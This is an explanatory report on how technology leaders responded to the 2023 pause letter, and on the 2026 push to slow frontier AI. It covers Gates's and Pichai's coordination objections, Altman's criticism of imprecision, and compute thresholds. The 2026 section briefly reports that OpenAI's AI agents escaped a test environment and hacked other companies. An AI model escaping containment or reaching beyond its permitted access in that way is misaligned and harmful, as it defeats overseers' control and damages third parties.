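# How technology leaders answered the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month AI pause

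## The letter and who in the industry answered it

In late March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from new technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023; "the pause letter"). It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. GPT-4 was the company's most capable language model, a program that learns from vast quantities of text how to produce text of its own. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, but no agreed pause followed.

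### What the letter asked for

FLI claimed that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". It warned that such systems might flood the media with falsehoods, take over people's jobs and eventually escape human control. It said laboratories were racing to build systems that not even their makers could "understand, predict, or reliably control". FLI concluded that developers should build powerful AI only once they were confident that its effects would be good and its risks manageable, and that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions for everyone. It also quoted OpenAI, which had written in February that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit the growth of the computing power they used. FLI said that point had come.

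The request had six parts:

1. The pause was to begin immediately and last at least six months.
2. It covered only the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". A training run is the long computation that produces a new model. Releasing the model and building products on it come afterwards.
3. It had to be "public and verifiable".
4. It had to include "all key actors".
5. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium, that is, a compulsory halt.
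6. Laboratories and independent experts should use the time to write shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing them. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

FLI also wanted developers to work with governments on new regulators for AI, tracking of the most capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated material, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

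A good deal lay outside the pause. FLI spelled this out on 31 March in a set of answers to common questions, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Other AI research could continue, and so could the use of systems already on the market. OpenAI could have gone on selling GPT-4 for the whole six months. FLI thought that only a very small group of companies could train anything beyond it. (People in the field call models at or near the highest capability of their day frontier models.)

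On the letter's first day, Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, noted that FLI had not defined "powerful" or explained how anyone would verify a pause. FLI's FAQ partly addressed the definition. It said that most researchers accept the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for how powerful the resulting model is, so a pause could apply to runs above a certain amount of computation, known as a compute threshold. FLI did not propose a figure. It also restated the request as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4", which is not quite the same request, since better data or methods can make a model more capable without making it larger. On verification, FLI offered little beyond the tracking of computing power that it had already asked for.

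The FAQ covers competition in more detail. FLI believed that the laboratories would themselves like a pause but felt pressure to keep going. This is a coordination problem, in which each party might accept a restraint if all the others did but loses by accepting it alone. According to FLI, a public commitment by every laboratory at once would relieve the pressure. FLI also said that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. It conceded that the measures on its longer list would take more than six months, but hoped the pause would help build the political will for them.

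FLI cited human cloning and the modification of inherited human genes as precedents for a pause, since society had held back both technologies. Its fullest example was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA worked out rules for resuming them. FLI credited that meeting with huge progress in biotechnology afterwards.

### Who wrote it, and how it came out

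FLI's staff wrote the letter. They consulted AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and the heads of several AI non-profits. According to the FAQ, the other signatories learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign. They included Elon Musk, whose name led most of the headlines. Max Tegmark, a physicist and FLI's president, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that Musk had no part in the drafting. But Musk's foundation was a major donor to FLI, and BBC's *Elon Musk among experts urging a halt to AI training* noted that FLI listed him as an external adviser.

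The letter is dated 22 March, a week before most people could read it. FLI had given it to journalists under embargo, so they had agreed not to publish before a set time. TIME's *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023) went up at 12:01 a.m. in New York on Wednesday 29 March, so the embargo probably ended at midnight. NHPR's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the 'out-of-control' artificial intelligence race* (2023) dates the release to Wednesday, while VICE's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* dates it to Tuesday. Time zones may explain the difference, since midnight in New York is 9 p.m. on Tuesday in California, but somebody had also broken the embargo by sharing the letter on social media.

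The leak let false names onto the list before FLI was ready to check them. Gorrell reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, had both appeared near the top of the list before the official release. Anthony Aguirre of FLI told him that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and tightened its checks. Altman's name then reappeared after the release, along with that of the rapper Ja Rule. VICE also found impostors posing as Xi Jinping and as Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta. FLI stopped displaying new names while it caught up. For a while Altman seemed to be calling on his own company to stop, but neither he nor Gates signed the letter.

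The letter had more than 1,100 signatures on 29 March and more than 1,800 two days later. FLI put the total at 27,565 on 5 May, and the letter's web page later showed 31,810. According to FLI's FAQ, which it kept updating, the signatories included more than 1,800 chief executives. That number is somewhat uncertain because FLI vouched for the names at the top of the list but not for everyone below them. It also doesn't show how many of those executives ran companies that could train a large model.

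### The executives who signed

Axios, in *AI's great "pause" debate*, found the technology industry split over the letter, and the list of signatories bears this out. Besides Musk, who then ran Tesla, SpaceX and Twitter, it includes:

- Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple
- Emad Mostaque, chief executive of Stability AI, which helped to create the image generator Stable Diffusion
- Connor Leahy, chief executive of Conjecture, a smaller AI laboratory
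- Evan Sharp, co-founder of Pinterest
- Chris Larsen, co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple
- Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype and of FLI itself
- Craig Peters, chief executive of Getty Images

None of the signatories ran OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Anthropic, so their signatures did not commit any of the leading AI companies to a pause.

Several signatories had little faith in the pause itself. Mostaque told WIRED, for its report *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, that it was time to put commercial priorities aside and pause. On Twitter, however, he said he did not think six months was the best idea or agree with everything in the letter, but found some interesting things in it.

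According to Pringle's *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak isn't scared of A.I* (2023), Wozniak said in early May that he had signed the letter because people he trusted were signing it, not because of anything he had read about the technology. He also thought global regulation was impossible. A few days later he told the BBC that "we can't stop the technology", though he still wanted rules to hold large companies to account (Fortune, 2023).

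Musk was the bluntest, saying at the VivaTech conference in France on 16 June that he had never expected anyone to agree to the pause and had wanted to state his view for the record (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). So at least two of the best-known signatories shared the critics' doubt that a halt was achievable but, unlike the critics, thought the request was worth making.

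Some employees of the leading laboratories signed too. FLI's list of prominent signatories includes three researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory: Zachary Kenton, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, who also co-founded FLI. VICE reported signatures from Microsoft staff and none from OpenAI. FLI's list includes nobody from Anthropic, but it is a selection, so a less well-known employee could have signed without appearing on it.

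### The laboratories' first silence

When the letter came out, the companies it was aimed at said almost nothing. On the morning of 29 March, Kahn had received no comment from OpenAI, Microsoft or Google. Anthropic replied but neither accepted nor rejected the pause. A spokesperson called it helpful that people were starting to debate ways of making AI safer, and pointed to an earlier company post on safety.

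OpenAI first answered later that day through a spokesperson, Hannah Wong, who told WIRED that the company had spent more than six months working on the safety of GPT-4 after training it. She also denied that OpenAI was training a successor, which an early draft of the letter had wrongly claimed. In the comments WIRED published, she neither accepted nor rejected the pause.

Sundar Pichai of Google was the first head of a leading AI company to respond at any length, on a podcast released on 31 March. Mollman (2023), in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn*, reported the interview and added that Microsoft had declined to comment. Altman gave his view in mid-April.

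Others responded, and by 30 March Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, had sorted their criticism into five kinds: that the signatories exaggerated what AI could do, that a pause would not help with existing harms, that no industry will stop making money, that China would gain, and that government intervention would set a bad precedent. University researchers made most of the first two kinds of criticism, people in business made the third and fourth, and Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who ran the startup Landing AI, made the fifth.

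The table lists the main dated replies from people who did not sign the letter. All but one respond to the letter or the pause it proposed. The exception is from 30 May, when Altman, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Kevin Scott of Microsoft signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. The statement, from the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, does not mention a pause. Fortune (2023) compared it with the pause letter because many who signed the statement had not signed the letter.

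| Date (2023) | Speaker and role | Place | Type of objection | Link to the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March | Hannah Wong, spokesperson, OpenAI | Comment to WIRED | None; described safety work on GPT-4 | Direct |
| 29 March | Unnamed spokesperson, Anthropic | Comment to Fortune, in Kahn | None; welcomed the debate | Direct |
| 29 March | Andrew Ng, chief executive, Landing AI | Twitter, in Kahn | Only governments could enforce it; bad policy; benefits of AI | Direct |
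| 29 March | Aaron Levie, chief executive, Box (cloud storage) | Summit held by Axios | No concrete proposals | Direct |
| 29 March | Tim Hwang, chief executive, FiscalNote (regulatory data) | Interview, in Meyer | Too much money and competition | Direct |
| By 30 March | Daniel Castro, director, Center for Data Innovation (industry-funded think tank) | Statement, in Axios | Lost benefits; advantage to China | Direct |
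| By 30 March | Daniel Petre, technology investor | Australian Financial Review, in Meyer | China and Russia would not stop | Direct |
| 31 March | Sundar Pichai, chief executive, Google | Hard Fork podcast, in Mollman | Cannot work without governments | Direct |
| 31 March | Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist, Hugging Face (AI company) | Interview with Reuters | Unclear dividing line; neglect of present harms | Direct |
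| 4 April | Bill Gates, co-founder, Microsoft | Interview with Reuters, in Pringle | Unclear who would stop, and why | Direct |
| 13 April | Sam Altman, chief executive, OpenAI | Event at MIT | Too little technical precision | Direct |
| 30 May | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Scott | Joint statement, in Fortune | None; called extinction risk a global priority | Made by the press |
| Mid-June | Aidan Gomez, chief executive, Cohere (language models) | Financial Times, in Mollman | Impossible to carry out; a distraction | Direct |

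Executives and investors raised three main objections. Some, of whom Pichai and Gates are the best known, argued that nobody could make everyone stop, so a company or country that paused would fall behind. Altman complained that FLI had not said precisely what should stop. Others, including Ng on 29 March, argued that stopping would do more harm than good by delaying useful technology or giving less careful rivals an advantage. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a prominent investor in AI, dismissed the letter as virtue signalling with no real effect.

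## Who could stop? Gates, Pichai and the problem of coordination

Within a week of the letter's release, Sundar Pichai and Bill Gates both objected that nobody could make everyone stop. Of the two, only Pichai ran a company that could have paused, though Gates had co-founded Microsoft, which was funding OpenAI.

### Gates's interview with Reuters

Gates spoke to Reuters on Monday 3 April 2023, in an interview published the next day. According to the Reuters text in Citizen Digital's *Bill Gates says calls to pause AI won't 'solve challenges'*, these were his first public comments since the letter came out. "I don't think asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges," he said. He did not understand who FLI thought could stop, whether "every country in the world" would agree to, or why they should. He also thought a pause would be complicated to enforce. He said AI clearly had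 "huge benefits" and people needed to "identify the tricky areas".

Reuters quoted no examples of tricky areas. But Gates had published an essay on AI on 21 March, and *'It won't solve the challenges'* (Pringle, 2023) quoted his view in it that the world needed to "establish the rules of the road". Worldwide rules also require agreement between countries, so part of Gates's objection to a pause applies to his alternative too. It applies less strongly, though, because a country can regulate the AI products used within its borders whatever other countries do, whereas a pause in training achieves much less if some of the leading laboratories ignore it.

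### Pichai on Hard Fork

Pichai had been more sympathetic on 31 March, when he appeared on Hard Fork, a technology podcast hosted by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. He said the concern had merit and he was glad people were discussing it, though he might not agree with all the details.

Roose then asked whether Google would consider pausing. Pichai replied that he did not see how anyone would do it. Roose suggested that Pichai could email his engineers to say they were taking a six-month break. *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) quotes his answer as "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" Pichai saw "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved". He thought FLI had meant the letter as "a conversation starter", and that people should take their time thinking about these issues.

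Roose called the difficulty "sort of a collective action problem", which is another name for a coordination problem. Mollman later credited Roose's phrase to Pichai. Pichai did make the same point in his own words, telling the hosts that nobody can get safety in AI unilaterally. He compared AI with climate change, which also affects everyone, and expected the collective will to deal with AI to develop over time.

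Pichai also praised the Asilomar conference, the precedent that FLI had used. It fits his argument badly, because the biologists had stopped their experiments by agreement among themselves and Pichai himself described the meeting's outcome as "voluntary frameworks". He could have argued that university biologists had less money at stake than Google and its rivals, but he did not say so on the podcast.

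### Pichai on 60 Minutes

On 16 April CBS broadcast a long report on Google on *60 Minutes*. The transcript, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, does not mention the letter or a pause. When the interviewer, Scott Pelley, asked whether society was prepared, Pichai saw "a mismatch" between how fast institutions adapt and how fast the technology was moving, but he took some hope from how early people had begun to worry. He also said that Google was holding back more advanced versions of its chatbot, Bard, for further testing. That would not have met FLI's request, which was about training new models, not releasing them.

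Pelley's narration paraphrased Pichai as telling the programme that society must adapt quickly, with regulation of AI in the economy, laws to punish abuse and treaties between nations. CBS News' companion article, *The AI revolution*, also gives only a paraphrase. Pichai himself said "It's not for a company to decide", but he was ending an answer about alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. He wanted social scientists, ethicists and philosophers to take part in that work, and society to settle the questions it raised.

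The podcast is much better evidence of what Pichai thought about a pause than the interview, in which he was answering other questions. The interview is easy to mistake for a reply to the letter because it aired less than three weeks after the letter's release and raised similar concerns. Shortly before the passage on treaties, Pelley cited critics who thought that "the rush to AI comes too fast" and described competitive pressure driving it, which was also FLI's complaint. FLI had also written that unelected tech leaders should not make decisions about AI, and Pichai seemed to agree.

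### The argument step by step

Neither man set out the argument in full. Put together, their remarks suggest something like this:

1. A laboratory that pauses alone loses ground to rivals that keep training.
2. No laboratory, and no private body such as FLI, can make the others stop, least of all in other countries.
3. A laboratory will not accept the loss unless it can count on its rivals to stop too.
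4. So a voluntary pause will not begin, or will not last.

A simple game with two laboratories shows why this might be so. Each chooses whether to pause or continue without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are invented and show how much each laboratory likes the outcome, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Laboratory A's number comes first.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
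| **A continues** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing, because continuing gives it a lead. If B continues, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by continuing. So A does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both continue and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both paused.

Promises don't help here, since each laboratory gains by breaking its promise, but a penalty does. If a government takes more than 1 point from any laboratory that continues, the 4 drops below 3 and the 2 drops below 1, so pausing becomes the better choice in every case. This illustrates Pichai's reason for involving governments.

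FLI took the more hopeful view that the laboratories would welcome a joint pause. Swapping the 3s and 4s in the table represents this view, since each laboratory then prefers a joint pause to a lead of its own. If A expects B to pause, it will pause too, and neither has any reason to cheat. But if A expects B to continue, it still does better by continuing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. The laboratories would then need confidence in one another more than punishment, and a public commitment that everyone could verify might be enough.

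So FLI and Pichai may have disagreed partly about what the laboratories wanted. Statements from 2023 do not settle this, but they show little confidence that a pause would happen. Aidan Gomez of Cohere called it "not plausibly implementable", as Mollman reported, and even Musk had signed without expecting anyone to agree. In a stag hunt, expecting others not to pause is enough to keep everyone from pausing, even if they would all like to.

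The argument's weakest assumption is that a laboratory that pauses alone must lose a great deal. A laboratory more than six months ahead of its rivals would lose little by pausing for six months. One that feared causing a disaster itself might also prefer to stop, whatever its rivals did.

### How the objection fits the letter

FLI had already asked for much of what Gates and Pichai said was missing. It wanted a pause by "all key actors", so Gates's complaint about asking "one particular group" to pause is not quite fair. Gates also asked who could stop, and FLI's answer was the very few companies able to train a model beyond GPT-4. His question about whether every country would agree was harder for FLI, which had no way of getting governments to do so.

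Pichai's answer partly matches the letter's fallback, a government moratorium. But FLI wanted the laboratories to try first, whereas Pichai thought nothing would work without governments. He also did not ask for a moratorium. He told the podcast that AI was too important not to regulate, and "too important not to regulate well", which commits him to very little on pausing.

When Roose asked him directly, Pichai did not offer to pause Google's work if OpenAI, Microsoft and the other leaders paused theirs. In the game above, a laboratory gives up almost nothing by making such an offer, because it carries on as before if its rivals refuse. The risk is that a rival accepts and then trains in secret, which is why FLI wanted the pause to be verifiable.

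A better reason to involve governments than the one he gave is that competitors may break competition law if they agree to limit what they develop. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that some useful forms of coordination between AI companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Pichai and Gomez correctly predicted that no voluntary pause would happen. This is weaker evidence for their argument than it seems, because both men ran companies that trained language models. Pichai in particular was one of the few people who could have proved the prediction wrong by agreeing to pause.

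### China

The coordination problem gets worse when the laboratories are in different countries. Suppose a government can penalise A for continuing but cannot reach B. A pauses to avoid the penalty. B sees this and continues, since 4 is better than 3. A ends up with 1, the worst result in the table. The penalty would have solved the problem if both laboratories were in the same country, but here it gives B's country the lead.

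After Castro and Petre, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, also raised China in 2023. He told NPR that "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here", according to Mollman. Hinton had left Google that year to warn about the dangers of AI, so the objection did not come only from people who wanted faster development.

FLI replied that other countries could not catch up in six months. If that was right, the pause would have shortened the American lead without ending it. But the reply applies only to a short pause, and six months was FLI's minimum. If the pause had lasted until all the measures FLI wanted were ready, FLI would have needed a different answer, probably an agreement that included China.

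### The same problem in 2026

By the summer of 2026, people at the leading laboratories were using Pichai's argument to ask for help in slowing down. On 4 June Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, the first leading laboratory to do so, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two other companies.

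A week later, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automating AI research might speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", so society might need "the option to buy time". But they said each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow them all together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

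This is a smaller request than FLI's. The signatories set no date or length and asked no company to stop anything. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that "they don't want a pause." They wanted to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party. They also turned to government first, whereas FLI had turned to the laboratories.

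The signatories were much closer to the decisions than most of those who had signed in 2023. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. The signature count on the statement's web page rose from 1,171 to 1,386. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI, which had helped shape the wording, and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

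Some signatories added comments that bear on the two games. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would create something players in a stag hunt lack, which is common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Everyone would know it and know that the others knew it. He also wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. In a comment on a later copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had since left, wrote that the idea "works only if it is done internationally", a difficulty Gates had also raised in 2023.

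Gates's position had shifted by then. On 26 August 2026 he published an essay, *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026), in which he wrote that he would "likely support" a credible plan for slowing AI worldwide. "However, I don't think that's going to happen," he added, as Fried reported in *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026). He told Fried in an interview that he saw "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the current course. He no longer seemed puzzled about why anyone would want to stop, but he still had doubts about who could make it happen. He proposed an international organisation that would borrow from nuclear inspections and aviation regulation, and in *My open letter to Congress about AI* he urged American lawmakers to make AI their top priority.

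On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the July statement, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improved their models. He still thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra months. This objection differs from Pichai's. Amodei also said that pacing did not mean halting training. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had.

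His plan had three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

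Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him within hours. Hassabis wrote that the details needed work but "the direction is correct". In her comment on the July statement, the Google researcher Stephanie Chan had already named Hassabis as one of the leaders who publicly supported being able to slow down, but none of this committed Google to a particular limit.

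David Sacks, a former Trump official, responded with a version of the question that Roose had put to Pichai, challenging OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Amodei had committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators whatever others did, and Altman said that OpenAI would follow. But letting evaluators in harms a company much less than falling behind, so a laboratory can take that step before its rivals do. The limits on progress still depended on other companies and on governments. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed competition, profit and resistance from President Trump among the obstacles.

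Amodei kept the China objection too, but stated it more precisely than the critics of 2023 had. He thought democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, above all China. If they slowed by more, Chinese projects would pull ahead. FLI's reply about six months had relied on the same reasoning, since it assumed the lead was longer than the pause.

To get beyond that limit, Amodei needed China's cooperation. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest agreement to reach. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing to a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent. China showed little sign of wanting to slow down. Berkowitz found no similar change of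 mind there, and the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported that China was calling the campaign a "Cold War tactic".

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. But he now proposed legislation that would include speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the United States and China had set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, though it did not oblige either country to slow down.

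## What would be paused? Altman's objection and OpenAI's plans

Sam Altman's complaint, unlike those of Gates and Pichai, was that FLI had not said precisely enough what should stop. He also said several times that spring that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, the expected successor to GPT-4, which would mean that the company most people associated with the letter had little to pause.

### Altman's first replies

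On 29 March, Altman told the Wall Street Journal that the letter was in some sense "preaching to the choir", since OpenAI had long been talking about the same dangers. He added that OpenAI had not started training GPT-5.

On 13 April he spoke by video to an event at MIT, and the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about the letter. Altman agreed with parts of it. He wanted developers to move cautiously and thought "the safety bar has got to increase" as models became more capable. But he said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". That wording suggests he thought a pause was needed somewhere, though he did not say where.

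According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says There’s No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*, Altman said OpenAI was "doing other things on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues the letter had left out. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) took him to mean plug-ins, which OpenAI had introduced in late March. The plug-ins let GPT-4 browse the internet, run code and use other companies' software.

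Altman also cited OpenAI's safety work on GPT-4, as his spokesperson had in March. OpenAI did that work after training the model, so it would not have met FLI's request.

### The missing words about GPT-5

Altman told the MIT audience that an earlier version of the letter had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not, and won't for some time," he said, calling the letter "sort of silly" for that reason.

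The earlier version did exist. On 29 March, WIRED's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* quoted FLI as asking for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 "(including the currently-being-trained GPT-5)". Those words are not in the published letter, and WIRED added a note that evening saying that a draft had contained an error. WIRED was probably quoting the embargoed copy.

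FLI may have picked up the mistake from investment analysts. The Decoder noted that in February Morgan Stanley had concluded from Nvidia's graphics chip sales data that OpenAI was training GPT-5.

By mid-April, Altman was mocking a claim that FLI had already removed from the letter. But removing it left the letter with no concrete example of what the pause would cover.

### The Senate hearing

On 16 May Altman testified under oath to a subcommittee of the US Senate. He appeared with Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had signed the letter. The official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

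Senator Josh Hawley asked whether the signatories had been right to want a six-month moratorium on "any further AI development". Marcus corrected him, saying FLI had asked to halt only "a very specific thing, which would be systems like GPT-5". Marcus said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". He would rather have stopped companies from releasing AI to something like 100 million people until they had a good safety case, meaning an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to use.

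Hawley then asked Altman whether he would pause development for six months or longer. "We are not currently training what will be GPT-5," Altman said, and the company had no plans to do so in the next six months. But he thought "the frame of the letter is wrong". He cared about audits, red teaming (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses) and safety standards that a model had to pass before training. He did not know what would happen when the six months ended, and asked, "Do we pause for another six?" He wanted to build on the standards OpenAI had used for GPT-4 rather than have a "calendar-clock pause".

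Altman expected that OpenAI would sometimes find something it did not understand and "need to take a pause". He said it had so far seen nothing worrying enough to keep it from training the next model.

Montgomery wanted to "prioritize ethics and responsible technology as opposed to pausing development". When Hawley suggested that a pause might help people write safety protocols, she replied, "I'm not sure how practical it is to pause," but agreed that the protocols should be a priority. Earlier in the hearing she had asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, an approach that hardly depends on which training runs count as more powerful than GPT-4.

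FLI's shared safety protocols partly answered Altman's question about the end of the six months, but FLI had not said what should happen if the protocols weren't ready by then. A safety test avoids this problem because a laboratory can continue as soon as it passes. However, someone has to write the test first, and Altman did not offer to wait until it was written.

His own proposal was not very precise either. A model cannot pass anything "before training" because it does not exist until a laboratory has trained it. Perhaps he meant that the previous model should pass, or that outsiders should review the plan for the new one.

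### Two gaps in the request

Altman never set out his objection in full, but his remarks contain two separate criticisms:

1. FLI gave no measure of power, so a laboratory could not always tell whether the pause covered a planned training run.
2. Some of the danger comes from what people do with a model after its training, which FLI's pause did not cover.

Marcus gave the senators a good example of the second problem. Within weeks of the plug-ins' release, outside programmers had built Auto-GPT, free software that gave language models direct access to the internet, the ability to write source code and more autonomy. They didn't have to train a model more powerful than GPT-4 to build it. Marcus feared that it would create security risks.

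So Altman was right that FLI had left something out, but the omission is an odd argument for doing less. If plug-ins were dangerous, FLI should have asked OpenAI to pause those as well, and Altman could have paused them without FLI's help. Marcus applied the argument more fully than Altman did, since he wanted to hold back releases.

The first problem would have arisen if, for example, OpenAI had given GPT-4 extra training to make it better at writing code. Under the letter's wording, the result could have counted either as a system more powerful than GPT-4 or as GPT-4 with improvements.

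FLI's answer in its FAQ was a compute threshold, based on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. A common rule of thumb estimates that number as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The laboratory chooses both quantities, so it knows before training whether the run will cross a given threshold, though it cannot know exactly what the finished model will be able to do.

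OpenAI had made it harder for FLI to draw that line. As Gizmodo pointed out, the company withheld GPT-4's size and training computation from its technical report, citing competition and safety. Altman complained about imprecision while his own company kept the most useful number secret. Still, FLI could have set the line at a round number, as lawmakers later did.

### Altman's thresholds and the ones lawmakers chose

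At the same Senate hearing, Altman suggested much the same solution as FLI. Senator Jon Ossoff asked him how a law should define the AI it regulates. Altman said the easiest way would be to set a compute threshold, though he was not sure it was the best. He said the threshold would have to come down over time as developers found more efficient methods.

Altman preferred thresholds based on what a model could do, which he thought would be more accurate but harder to write. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he suggested the ability to manipulate a person's beliefs or behaviour and the ability to help create new biological agents. Such thresholds suit a rule about releasing models better than a pause on training them, because a laboratory usually has to do much of the training before anyone can test for these abilities.

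Altman wanted a new agency to license developers above the threshold and revoke the licences of those that broke safety standards. He wanted to spare smaller companies and researchers this burden. He also warned that regulation might slow American companies enough for China to get ahead.

Lawmakers and regulators mostly chose compute:

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
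| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10²⁶ | Developers had to report training plans and safety tests to the government, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | Developers must assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Large developers must publish a safety framework; developers must report critical safety incidents |

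The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American ones. Developers may train models above any of these thresholds, but they take on extra duties when they do.

The EU can also place a model below its compute threshold in the stricter category because of its capabilities, so its rules combine both of Altman's methods. California counts compute from later training as well as the original run, so it would cover some work "on top of GPT-4". But giving a finished model a web browser requires no training, so a compute threshold cannot measure the added risk.

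### OpenAI's statement of February 2023

Altman's objection is also hard to reconcile with the passage FLI had quoted from OpenAI about limiting the growth of computing power "at some point". The passage comes from *Planning for AGI and beyond* (24 February 2023), in which OpenAI also wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's CEO says governments should be aware of AI training*, Altman wanted governments to know about training "above a certain scale".

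OpenAI had therefore already accepted that developers could measure and limit computation. But it did not specify the scale, the rate of growth or the point at which the limit should begin, so its statement had the same fault that Altman found in FLI's letter.

In OpenAI's defence, limiting growth is milder than a halt, because a laboratory could go on training larger models as long as each was not too much larger than the last. The words "at some point" also left OpenAI free to disagree when FLI declared that the time had come. Whether it had come was arguably the real dispute, and a more exact definition would not have resolved it. Altman addressed this most directly in the Senate, where he said he saw no reason not to train another model.

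### What the pause would have stopped

A six-month pause starting on 22 March, the date on the letter, would have ended on 22 September. Altman denied on 29 March and again on 13 April that OpenAI was training GPT-5. Six months from his Senate testimony ran to 16 November, almost two months after the pause would have ended. The Decoder reported that in early June he told an audience in India that "we are nowhere close to it". By his account, FLI's minimum pause would not have delayed GPT-5's training, though a longer one might have.

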